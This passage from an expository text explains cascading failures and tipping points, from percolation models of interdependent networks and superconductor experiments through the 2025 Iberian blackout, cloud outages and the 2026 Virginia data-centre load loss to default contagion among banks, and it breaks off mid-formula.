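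For one network, the right-hand side falls steadily toward 1 as u approaches zero, so the giant component can shrink all the way to nothing as p falls. For two networks, the right-hand side is large both when u is large and when u is close to zero. A small giant component is harder to sustain than a medium-sized one, because few of the nodes connected to it in one network are also connected to it in the other. The right-hand side is smallest when e^u = 1 + 2u, which gives u = 1.2564 and pk = 2.4554. Both networks therefore collapse at p = 2.4554/k, when the giant component still contains a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes. At any lower p, the only solution is u = 0.

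With four links per node, the threshold is 61.4%, compared with 25% for a single network, and the working part falls from 31% to zero in one step.

| Share of nodes surviving the initial failure | Working part, one network | Working part, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0 |
| 30% | 9% | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

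The jump has the same mathematical form as the one in the lake equation. Just above the threshold, the formula has two positive solutions, one stable and one unstable, which merge and vanish at the threshold. The slow middle of the cascade corresponds to the long delay just past a tipping point in the lake equation. Buldyrev and colleagues find that the number of steps in the cascade grows without limit as p approaches the threshold from below, in proportion to 1/√(threshold − p).

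Interdependence also changes the effect of hubs. Buldyrev and colleagues compared networks with the same mean degree and found that a wider spread of degrees, which makes a single network more robust, makes a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, in which case it fails when that node does. A network with large hubs must also have many poorly connected nodes to keep the same mean degree.

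### Does the jump survive weaker assumptions?

Few real networks depend on each other completely. A power station may have manual controls, and a telephone exchange may have a generator. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) therefore models two networks in which only a fraction of the nodes in each depend on the other. The collapse is still sudden when this dependence is strong, but it becomes gradual when the dependence is weak.

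If two random networks, A and B, have the same mean degree and every node in B depends on A, the jump disappears when fewer than about 21% of the nodes in A depend on B. At this threshold, in networks with an average of four links per node, about 46% of A's nodes must survive to keep B working, down from 61% under full dependence. Similarly, the lake equation has no jump when the feedback strength b is low enough. Failures still pass back and forth between weakly dependent networks, so a cascade can occur even when the transition is smooth.

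The figure of 21% does not apply to all layouts. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studies square grids whose nodes link only to their immediate neighbours, and finds that any dependence between two such grids, however slight, makes the collapse abrupt. A single grid falls apart once the share of surviving nodes falls to 59.3%, while two fully dependent grids fall apart at 82.6%. This is less reassuring for infrastructure, much of which is spread over a surface with mostly short links. *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012) finds that when networks with large hubs are partially dependent, the working part can drop sharply and then shrink smoothly to zero.

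A different model shows how easily researchers can mistake a steep transition for a jump. *Explosive percolation in graphs* (2011) describes a process that Achlioptas and colleagues introduced in 2009. It starts with unconnected nodes and adds links one at a time. Each step draws two possible links at random and adds only one, by a rule that tends to favour joining small clusters. This delays the formation of a giant component. When one appeared in simulations, it grew so fast that the transition looked discontinuous, and it became known as "explosive percolation". But near the threshold the cluster sizes had the heavy-tailed distribution typical of continuous transitions, which soon raised doubts that it was discontinuous.

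Riordan and Warnke then proved in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous* (2011) that there is no jump. According to *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015), the proof covers every process of this kind and a larger class. The simulations were misleading because every simulated network is finite, and a very steep curve in a finite network looks vertical.

The jump in Buldyrev and colleagues' model does not have this weakness, because it follows from an equation for infinitely large networks rather than from extrapolated simulations. Whether a transition is discontinuous or only very steep may not matter much to the operator of a network with ten thousand nodes, since a steep enough continuous transition could also destroy most of the network after a tiny further loss. It matters more to a researcher who wants to infer the mechanism from the data, because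 a sudden collapse in a finite network does not prove that the underlying transition is discontinuous.

### A laboratory test with superconductors

For more than a decade, the theory of interdependent networks had no laboratory test. In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) tested it with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. They stacked two grids of indium oxide, each with 31 stripes running in each direction. A film of aluminium oxide between the grids, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, lets heat through but not electricity. Within each grid, the stripes carry current and serve as the links. Heat passing between the grids makes them depend on each other.

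The researchers slowly warmed and cooled the sample a few degrees above absolute zero and measured the resistance of each grid. When they ran a current through one grid at a time, its resistance rose smoothly as it warmed and fell along the same path as it cooled. Stronger currents made the change steeper, but it remained smooth and reversible. The change happened at a different temperature in each grid.

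When the researchers ran the same current of more than about 15 microamperes through both grids at once, the grids switched together and abruptly. They also became superconducting again only at a lower temperature than the one at which they had stopped, an effect called hysteresis. The proposed explanation is a cascade that goes back and forth between the grids. When a segment of one grid loses its superconductivity, its heat warms the segment directly above or below it in the other grid. If that segment switches too, the current in its grid takes other routes, overloads segments elsewhere, and creates new hot spots that heat the first grid.

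The experiment is good evidence that dependence can turn a smooth transition into an abrupt one, because the same two grids had smooth transitions when they ran separately. Simulations using the grids' measured properties reproduced the jump. In these simulations, the resistance stayed nearly constant for a long time during the cascade, much like the slow middle of the calculation for two random networks. The experiment did not test the figure of 2.4554/k, however, because the grids are not random networks and their dependence varies with the current.

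Later work suggests that one network can be enough. *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) reports the same abrupt change, with hysteresis, in a single superconducting layer whose segments heat one another. A glass base strengthens this effect because it conducts heat poorly and keeps it near the segments, so one segment is more likely to set off another. On this account, the abrupt change comes from two kinds of interaction reinforcing each other, whether they are in one network or two.

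In the usual abstract models, a dependence is equally strong at any distance, and long-range dependence destabilises the network. Heat, however, weakens as it spreads out. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a model calibrated to experiments, long-range heating could help the material stay superconducting as it warmed. The same may be true of other networks where a failure affects each node less the more widely its influence spreads, so a modeller needs to know how the strength of a dependence changes with distance.

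### Networks whose nodes can tip

In all the models so far, a node is either working or failed. In *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks*, Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues (2019) gave every node its own version of the lake equation. Each node has two stable states, near 0 and near 1, and tips from the lower state to the higher when the stress on it exceeds about 0.18. Each link adds stress to the node it points to, equal to the coupling strength d times the state of the node it comes from. A neighbour therefore adds almost no stress before it tips and about d afterwards.

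If a node has only one neighbour, that neighbour can tip it only when the coupling strength, d, is greater than about 0.18. The simulations raised the stress on one randomly chosen node in a network of 100 until it tipped. In random networks, cascades often occurred at lower coupling strengths. Krönke and colleagues attribute this to small patterns of links. If node 1 influences node 3 both directly and through node 2, a slight shift in node 2 adds to the stress on node 3, as in Brummitt and colleagues' chain of three. Networks with many triangles contain many such patterns and were considerably more vulnerable to cascades.

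In random networks, at a coupling strength where about half the simulations produced a large cascade, usually either almost all the remaining nodes tipped or almost none did. In networks with large hubs, large cascades usually stopped before reaching the whole network, because many nodes had too few links to receive enough stress to tip.

Krönke and colleagues also found that adding links makes a network more vulnerable, whereas dense networks resist cascades in Watts's model. This is because neighbours' influences add up in Krönke's model but are averaged in Watts's. With a coupling strength of 0.1, two tipped neighbours put a stress of 0.2 on a node, which is enough to tip it whether it has three neighbours or thirty. In Watts's model, two failed neighbours out of thirty are far below a threshold of 0.18. To predict whether more connections would make a real network safer, we need to know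 whether its healthy nodes actively support their neighbours or merely do no harm.

### Interactions among three nodes

A link joins two nodes, but some influences involve a group. Two friends who share an opinion might sway a third person more than the sum of their separate influences. In *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks*, Ghosh and Shrimali (2025) added these group influences, called *higher-order interactions*, to a network of tipping nodes. Wherever three nodes are all linked to one another, each receives extra stress in proportion to the product of the other two nodes' states.

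A three-way interaction, in which the product of two nodes' states pushes on a third node, can start a cascade before a second node has tipped. Suppose node 1 has tipped and its ordinary links have shifted nodes 2 and 3 slightly. The small shift in node 2, multiplied by the state of node 1, pushes node 3 a little further, and the shift in node 3 does the same to node 2. If the three-way interaction is strong enough, these pushes grow until both nodes tip.

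In simulations of 100 nodes with an ordinary coupling strength of 0.05, only the first node tipped. Adding three-way interactions of strength 0.5 tipped nearly all of a random network and about 60% of a network with large hubs. In a network made mostly of links between near neighbours, three-way interactions of strength 0.3 were enough to tip almost every node.

In these comparisons, Ghosh and Shrimali left the ordinary links in place and added an extra push, up to ten times as strong by their measure, so it is unsurprising that more nodes tipped. The comparisons therefore do not show that group influence is more dangerous than the same amount of pairwise influence. Their more informative result is that the form of the interaction affects how tipping happens. When they removed the ordinary coupling from a system of three nodes, the two untipped nodes could stay at exactly zero until the three-way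 strength reached about 1, where zero became unstable. Usually, the untipped state disappears by merging with an unstable one.

Three-way interactions can also oppose tipping, as when a third person's disagreement weakens a consensus between two others. Ghosh and Shrimali tested this on a map of one Facebook user's friends. With a pairwise coupling strength of 0.08, the first node set off a cascade. When they added an opposing three-way interaction of strength 0.05, no other node tipped. Although the map came from real data, they did not measure how the friends influenced each other. The model assumes that every three mutual friends act as a group and that all groups have the same strength. To tell whether real friendships work this way, we would need data on how people change their minds in groups compared with in pairs.

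## Do power grids and computer networks fail this way?

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in mild and sunny weather, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years, and the first there in which the failure spread through rising voltage. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators spent most of a year investigating it. Their findings appear in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

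### The Iberian blackout

The voltage in a grid depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment in every cycle of the alternating current and does no useful work. Producing it raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long power lines produce reactive power when they carry little current, so a grid with many lightly loaded lines needs equipment that absorbs it. Spain relied mainly on generators and large coils called shunt reactors to absorb it.

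Twice in the half hour before the collapse, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and switching in more lines, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, POWER Magazine's summary of the panel's report. These measures lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. When the voltage dipped during the swings, operators had also disconnected some of the shunt reactors they would soon need.

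From 12:32, the voltage climbed in many places at once, and power plants began to disconnect.

| Time | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants cut output or disconnect, and local networks draw more from the main grid | about 525 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking several plants with it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
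| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | |
| 12:33:29 | Both countries are without power | all demand, about 31,500 MW |

The transformer near Granada was carrying about 1% of the demand that the two countries lost half a minute later. Its disconnection mattered because the plants behind it had been absorbing reactive power. Without them, the voltage rose at other plants. Automatic protection then disconnected those plants too, which raised the voltage further. The loss near Badajoz came nineteen seconds after the one near Granada, but the next group of plants disconnected only about one second after that.

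Spanish rules at the time strengthened this positive feedback. Wind and solar plants had to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. When large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Plants that adjusted their absorption in response to the voltage would have provided negative feedback.

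Spain's grid also had almost no safety margin for high voltage. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt lines between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435, and its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the panel's interim report, puts the voltage near Granada at 417.9 kilovolts just before the transformer disconnected, which was within even the stricter 420-kilovolt limit. The transformer's protection had reacted to high voltage on its other side, where the power plants were. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the rules.

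At 12:32, operators had connected only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which lower the grid's voltage. They had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Adding more heavy spinning generators, whose momentum steadies the grid's frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

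The panel found no single root cause and did not assign blame. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that the combined circumstances went far beyond the usual safety criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) instead emphasizes a long-standing problem with voltage control. According to the review, fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025. EPRI is a non-profit research institute, but the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for its review, and Red Eléctrica was describing the failure of its own grid. The two accounts are compatible, because a grid can meet the criterion for the loss of one component and still be poorly prepared to control its voltage.

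The automatic defences worked as designed but did not help. When the frequency fell, they disconnected consumers to match demand to supply. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, and EPRI notes that cutting demand can make excess voltage worse.

Recovery took much longer than the collapse. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Engineers tried to restart several regions from their own power plants. The attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and elsewhere, so those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Failed telephone systems at generating companies and local network operators added to the delay.

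### Where the simple models miss it

The Iberian blackout most resembles the overload models. Every plant had a limit, and each failure increased the stress on the plants still running. But the stress was excess voltage, and light loading on the lines helped to cause it. In Motter and Lai's model, that spare capacity on the lines would count as protection.

The failures also jumped across the country. The first transformer was in the far south, and some of the plants that disconnected 20 seconds later were in Segovia, north of Madrid. Voltage affects a whole region at once, so a map of which plants connect to which lines would have been little help in predicting what would fail next. Timing also mattered in Spain, because the outcome depended on whether people could switch on reactors faster than the voltage rose. The simple models proceed in steps and don't represent how long each step takes.

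Dependence on another network, the mechanism in Buldyrev and colleagues' model, affected only the recovery. The blackout disabled some of the telephone systems that people needed to restore power, but this could not spread the blackout further because the whole grid was already down.

### What long blackout records show

We can learn little from a single event about how often large blackouts happen. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004), Carreras, Newman and colleagues analysed 15 years of North American records. They found that blackout sizes had a heavy-tailed distribution, whether measured by power lost, energy not delivered or customers affected.

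Carreras, Dobson and their co-authors described the tail as a *power law*. In a power law, the chance of an event larger than x is roughly

P(size > x) ≈ Kx^(−α)

where K sets how common large events are overall and α sets how quickly they become rarer with size. If α is 1, blackouts ten times as large are ten times as rare, at every scale.

Many researchers have claimed that their data follow a power law because the data form a roughly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) showed that this method is unreliable, because other distributions also look straight over a limited range. The paper replaced it with formal tests and applied them to 24 data sets, including one of 211 US blackouts between 1984 and 2002. A power law was plausible for blackouts that affected more than about 230,000 customers, but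 only about 59 were that large, and a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster, fitted about as well.

The difference matters for estimates of the worst cases. Clauset and colleagues estimated α for blackouts, in the notation above, at about 1.3, plus or minus about 0.3. If α is 1.3, the largest tenth of the blackouts in the tail account for nearly 60% of the customers affected. If α is 1.6, their share is about 42%. If α is 1, the average size of a blackout is theoretically infinite, and the largest few account for nearly everything. The records are good evidence that large blackouts are much more common than a bell curve would predict, but they give little basis for estimating the chance of a blackout larger than any on record. The power law must also stop holding above some size, because no blackout can exceed the total demand on the grid.

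A heavy tail does not prove that the failures spread from one component to another, either. Blackout records include outages caused by hurricanes and ice storms, which can cut off power to millions of people by bringing down lines and poles directly. If storm sizes have a heavy tail, blackout sizes might have one even without cascades.

### Three explanations for the heavy tail

In 1987, the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed a general explanation for heavy tails, which they called *self-organised criticality*. Their model resembles a sandpile on a grid of squares. Grains fall one at a time on random squares. A square that collects four grains topples and sends one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains pushed past the edge fall off. The pile eventually settles into a state where the next grain may move nothing or set off an avalanche across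 the whole grid, and the sizes of the avalanches have a heavy tail. The pile reaches this state without anyone adjusting it, because added grains steepen it and avalanches flatten it.

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2001) applied the idea to electricity in *An Initial Model for Complex Dynamics in Electric Power System Blackouts*. In their simulations, slowly growing demand pushes lines closer to their limits, and engineers strengthen the lines that overload in a blackout. These opposing pressures keep the grid near the point where large cascades become possible. If real grids behave this way, new capacity gives only temporary protection, because demand grows until it uses up the margin again. The 2004 analysis found some support for this in the timing of blackouts. The North American record showed moderate correlations over long periods, of the same form as those in a record of avalanches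 from a sandpile model.

Jean Carlson and John Doyle argued in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) that heavy tails can come from good design. Suppose an engineer has a fixed budget to protect a system against many possible faults, and the damage from each fault is inversely proportional to the money spent on it. The engineer minimises the expected damage by spending in proportion to the square root of each fault's probability. If one fault is 100 times rarer than another, it gets a tenth of the money and does ten times the damage, so the largest failures come from causes the designer had good reason to consider unlikely. Such a system copes well with the faults its designers planned for, but badly with those they did not foresee or whose probability they misjudged.

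The most recent proposal is that the heavy tail comes from the distribution of demand. City sizes have a heavy tail, so the demand for power at different points in a grid has one too. Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues prove in *Heavy Tails in Dynamic Flow Networks* (2026) that cascades of overloads can inherit this tail whatever the network's layout. In their model, a very large failure most often happens when one node has far more demand than the others. The proof covers a broad class of flow networks, and they work through examples from electricity, road traffic and processing systems.

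If they are right, adding capacity reduces K but generally leaves α unchanged. Suppose α is 1, and blackouts of more than 1,000 MW happen once in ten years and blackouts of more than 10,000 MW once in a hundred. An upgrade that halves K would reduce these frequencies to once in 20 years and once in 200, but blackouts of more than 10,000 MW would still be a tenth as common as those of more than 1,000 MW.

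Each of these explanations has weaknesses. Janicka and colleagues object that toppling in a sandpile spreads only to neighbouring squares, whereas overloads can appear far away. This criticism applies to the original sandpile but not to Dobson and colleagues' grid model, which calculates how power flows through the lines. Janicka and colleagues' theorem assumes that demand at each node is independent of demand at the others, but cities share weather and working hours. It also describes what happens as sizes grow without limit, while real grids are finite. The theorem shows that demand alone can produce a heavy tail, but not that demand is the main cause of the tail in the records.

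The Iberian blackout fits the second explanation best. Spain's automatic defences protected against a shortage of generation, which was a familiar danger, but were useless against one that continental Europe had never experienced. Contrary to what Dobson and colleagues' model would suggest, growing demand had not pushed the lines to their limits. The size of the blackout also seems to have depended on where the peninsula separated from the rest of Europe rather than on one exceptionally large city. But it is easy to match one event to a theory afterwards, so a better test would use many blackouts. Self-organised criticality predicts that safety margins shrink again after upgrades, while the inherited-demand explanation predicts that the largest blackouts cluster around the largest centres of demand.

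### Network maps and real power flows

Researchers can also test simple network models by comparing them with models that calculate how electricity flows. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack did this in *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information about Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* (2010), simulating random failures and deliberate attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test network. For each simulation, they calculated two measures of damage from the map of connections alone: the increase in the average path length between nodes, and the loss of connections between consumers and generators. They then estimated the size of the resulting blackout with a model of cascading failure in power networks.

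By all three measures, deliberate attacks did more damage than random failures, as the simple models predict. But which attacks were worst depended on the measure, and in individual simulations the map-based measures were only mildly correlated with the size of the blackout. An operator who used the map to choose which substations to protect could easily choose the wrong ones.

Part of the problem is that the links represent wiring, and the next line to overload may not be directly wired to the one that failed. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph That Is Not the Actual Grid Topology* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2017) builds a different network from many simulated cascades. It links two lines if the failure of one tended to precede the failure of the other. Cascades generated from this network were very similar in size to those in the detailed simulations. A model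 in which failure spreads along links can therefore work for power grids, but the links have to come from the grid's behaviour instead of its wiring. Because the test used simulated cascades, it shows only that the method can reproduce a detailed model, which may itself be wrong about real grids.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) tested the claim that interdependence makes networks fragile by comparing a percolation model like Buldyrev and colleagues' with three more detailed models of a power grid and its communications system. More connections between the two networks made them more vulnerable in the percolation model, but less vulnerable in all except the most extreme of the detailed models.

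The results differ because the communications system in the detailed models lets operators see overloaded lines and reduce the load on them before more lines fail. In the percolation model, a connection to another network can only transmit failure. Adding a connection makes a grid safer if the control it provides outweighs the new ways to fail, which depends on engineering details such as backup batteries. Buldyrev and colleagues' finding of sudden collapse is still correct for networks that meet their assumptions, but Korkali and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that most real grids do.

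### A cascade or a shared fault?

In a *common-cause failure*, a single fault reaches many components directly, so many computers can fail together without any of them causing the others to fail. One way to tell this from a cascade is to ask whether the later failures would still have happened if the earlier ones had been prevented.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software read memory it should not have read, which crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on restart until someone repaired them by hand.

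This was a common-cause failure. Its size depended on how many computers received the same update before anyone noticed the fault. No computer's crash caused another's, so protecting half of them would not have helped the rest, and models of spreading failure don't apply to this stage of the event.

Some of the consequences did spread. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its competitors recovered sooner. Its system for assigning crews had fallen so far behind that Delta struggled to match crews to flights even after the computers were running again.

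The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 also combined the two processes. According to Amazon's published account, two automated programs that maintain internet addresses interfered with each other late on 19 October, Pacific time. This left the address of DynamoDB, a widely used database service, blank for the company's data centres in northern Virginia. Every program that needed to look up the address failed at once, which was a common-cause failure.

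Engineers restored the address after about two and a half hours, but the outage continued for most of the next day. The system that starts new virtual servers used DynamoDB to keep track of physical machines, and it lost its claims on many of them while the database was unreachable. It then had so many claims to renew that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon's engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart parts of the system before it could catch up. Later, the backlog delayed the network settings of new servers. Automatic health checks marked some of these servers as faulty and took them out of service, which reduced capacity further. The system was starting servers normally again about 14 hours after the first fault.

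Computer scientists call a failure *metastable* if it sustains itself after its original cause is gone. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests per second and receives 80. A brief fault makes them all fail, and each user's software automatically retries once. The service now receives 160 requests per second. If overload makes every request time out, the retries continue and the service stays overloaded after the fault is repaired. It recovers only if new requests fall below 50 per second, since 50 new requests and 50 retries add up to 100. Between 50 and 100 new requests per second, the service can be either working or failed depending on its history, which is the same hysteresis as in the lake equation.

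*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found that such failures had caused at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade. Large computing services provide some of the clearest real examples of a tipping point combined with a cascade, because engineers can often identify the feedback and show that removing it restores the service.

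### Data centres that left the grid together

On 22 July 2026, a disturbance on the electricity grid caused many data centres in Virginia to drop their demand. Early reports put the loss at more than 3 gigawatts. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts it at about 3.8 gigawatts, the largest such loss experienced by PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states in the eastern United States. Dominion is the utility that serves much of Virginia.

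At 07:56, a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on a high-voltage line. Protective equipment isolated the fault within about a twentieth of a second, as it should have. But the fault had briefly disturbed the voltage across the area, and data centres switched to their own backup power. About 2,970 MW of demand had left the grid within half a minute, and another 1,099 MW left about a minute later. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total.)

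The first wave looks like a common-cause failure. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in POWER Magazine, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer who designs power systems for data centres, attributes it to companies copying the same designs from site to site: "correlated design produced correlated tripping." Equipment in each building monitored the voltage and switched to backup power at the first sign of trouble. This was sensible for any one building, but it meant that many buildings switched together.

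According to PJM, the second wave was a cascade. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect. The feedback in Spain was similar, although mainly generators disconnected there. Successive groups of disconnections in Spain after 12:32:57 grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW, whereas the second wave in Virginia was 37% as large as the first, and no third wave followed. Automatic equipment and operators had brought the voltage down by disconnecting capacitors, which produce reactive power.

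Wharton's timeline allows another explanation of the second wave. After a fault, automatic equipment switches the line back on to check whether the fault has cleared, and each failed attempt disturbs the voltage again. The last two attempts came at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30, and the second wave at 07:57:40. POWER Magazine describes a smaller event in July 2024, when about 1,500 MW left the same grid. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, found that most of the lasting loss happened at the third voltage dip. Some data centres had equipment that counted disturbances and typically switched to backup after three in one minute. If the same thing happened in 2026, part of the second wave was a delayed response to the original fault and would have happened even if no other data centre had left. Records from the data centres' equipment could show how much of the wave was a cascade.

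What would prevent a larger event depends on whether failures spread through the grid or happen together. Better control of high voltage would help stop a cascade, but data centres that respond to the same voltage dip would still disconnect together unless their owners changed the settings. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals for reliability requirements to the federal energy regulator in November 2026.

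PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. The loss was just under 4% of PJM's demand that morning, which was nearly 100,000 MW. The same loss in megawatts would have been about 12% of demand in Spain and Portugal just before their blackout.

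## Do financial crises and supply shortages spread this way?

A bank's *balance sheet* lists its assets (what it owns and is owed) and its liabilities (what it owes). Its *equity* is its assets minus its liabilities. A bank whose losses exceed its equity is insolvent, because it can no longer repay everyone in full.

Losses spread between banks in three main ways. When a bank defaults on its debts, its lenders lose money. When a bank has to sell assets in a hurry (a *fire sale*), their price drops, and other banks holding the same assets lose money too. When depositors or lenders lose confidence in a bank, they withdraw their funding, and the bank may have to call in its loans to other banks. A fire sale can hurt a bank that has never dealt with the seller, so a map of who owes money to whom shows only part of the danger.

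### Four balance sheets

*How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) gives an example of default contagion that also uses just four banks. Bank A has lent 150 to households. It owes 110 to depositors and 10 to each of banks B, C and D, so its equity is 10. B, C and D are each owed 50 on outside loans and 10 by A, and each owes 55 to depositors, leaving equity of 5. If A cannot repay in full, all its creditors lose the same proportion of what they are owed.

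| Loss on A's loans | Share of its debts that A repays | Loss to each of B, C and D | Insolvent banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | none |
| 45 | 75% | 2.5 | A |
| 80 | 50% | 5 | A |
| 82 | 49% | 5.14 | A, B, C and D |

The other banks absorb A's default when A loses 80, but all of them fail when A loses 82. Even then, the depositors of B, C and D lose only 0.14 per bank. In the example so far, losses only pass from one bank to another, so the total loss rises smoothly even though the number of failures jumps. Real bankruptcies also destroy value through legal fees, delays and lost lending. If every unit that A fails to repay destroys another half unit, B, C and D fail once A loses about 57.

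A fire sale lowers the threshold as well. If it cuts the price of the outside loans held by B, C and D by 5%, each bank survives with 2.5 of equity, but A's default then brings them down once A has lost more than 45 instead of 80. If the price falls by 10%, each loses all 5 of its equity even if A repays everything.

Withdrawals of funding work differently, because they can ruin a bank whose investments are sound. Suppose a bank has 20 in cash and 90 in long-term loans, and owes its depositors 100. Selling the loans at short notice brings in only two-thirds of their value. If depositors withdraw 40, the bank pays out its cash and sells loans worth 30 to raise the other 20. That leaves loans worth 60 to cover the remaining 60 of deposits. If they withdraw more than 40, the bank can no longer repay everyone who waits.

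A depositor who expects withdrawals to stay below 40 can safely wait, and one who expects more should withdraw at once. Either expectation comes true if enough people share it. The bank therefore has two stable outcomes, and 40 is the tipping point between them. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, treat such self-fulfilling crises as a separate type of systemic risk, because a change in beliefs can start one even when the bank's investments have not lost value. They show that debts between banks can also create self-fulfilling outcomes. If two banks each own only a claim of 1 on the other, both can pay as long as each expects the other to, and otherwise neither can.

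### Do more links make banks safer?

Banks lend to one another partly to share risk. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016) describes an influential model of this that Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale built in 2000. Banks in four regions hold deposits with one another. When customers in one region withdraw more than usual and customers in another withdraw less, the bank with spare cash covers the shortage. But if total withdrawals exceed the cash in the whole system, some bank must sell long-term assets at a loss, and the loss spreads to other banks through the deposits that were meant to protect them. It spreads most easily when the banks form a ring, because one neighbour takes the whole loss, which would be split among all the other banks if every bank held deposits with every other.

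Jackson and Pernoud illustrate the benefit of spreading loans across more borrowers. In their example, each bank has equity of 2 and has lent a total of 10 to other banks. A bank that has lent 2.5 to each of four others becomes insolvent if one of them repays nothing, while a bank that has lent 1 to each of ten others survives such a default. As in Watts's threshold model, additional links reduce the effect of a single failure.

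The protection disappears if the shock is large enough. Suppose eleven such banks have all lent 1 to one another and three of them fail together, repaying nothing. Each survivor loses 3, which is more than its equity, so they all fail too. If the banks had lent only within separate pairs, three failures could have brought down at most three more. Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia studied this "robust-yet-fragile" behaviour in 2010. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues analysed it in 2015 for a class of networks in which all banks have equally large debts and claims. In these networks, the system is safest when every bank spreads its debts evenly across all the others, as long as the spare funds in the system can absorb the shock. When the shock is larger, dense links help the failures spread.

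Other models also give different results for small shocks. In a model by Freixas, Parigi and Rochet, also from 2000, depositors are less likely to run when banks form a ring, because an insolvent bank can pass more of its losses on to others. Brusco and Castiglionesi (2007) also find a fully connected network less stable than a ring, because banks that feel protected make riskier investments. The results differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about how people respond to the links, so counting links is not enough to tell which network is more stable.

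Real networks also differ from the idealized ones in the theorems. *The systemic impact of edges in financial networks* (2025) calculated how each loan in a network of banks and firms changed the damage from shocks of various sizes. Most loans increased the damage, because the network was sparse and a typical loan did more to transmit losses than to share them. A few loans had a far larger effect than the rest.

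### Are default cascades likely?

Default cascades are easy to produce in models, but the evidence suggests they are rare. In *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, Upper (2011) reviewed studies that used data on what real banks owed one another to simulate the failure of one bank. In these simulations, contagious defaults were unlikely, but in some countries a cascade could destroy a large part of the banking system. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, though the collapse of the German bank Herstatt in 1974 arguably came close.

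This record is less reassuring than it seems, because governments usually step in. One study that Upper cites found that almost three-quarters of 104 bank failures involved a bailout. Loans between banks were certainly large enough to matter. At the end of 2006, in five of eight developed countries, the median bank had lent more to other banks than it had in equity.

Many of the simulations also assume that a failed bank repays its depositors before it repays other banks, which exaggerates contagion wherever the law treats both groups equally. They also assume that banks can sell their other assets at full value, which understates contagion by ruling out fire sales.

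Glasserman and Young's 2013 paper approaches the question mathematically. They compare a banking network with the same banks after removing all debts between them, and they prove a limit on how much the network can add to expected losses:

extra expected loss ≤ d / (1 − b)

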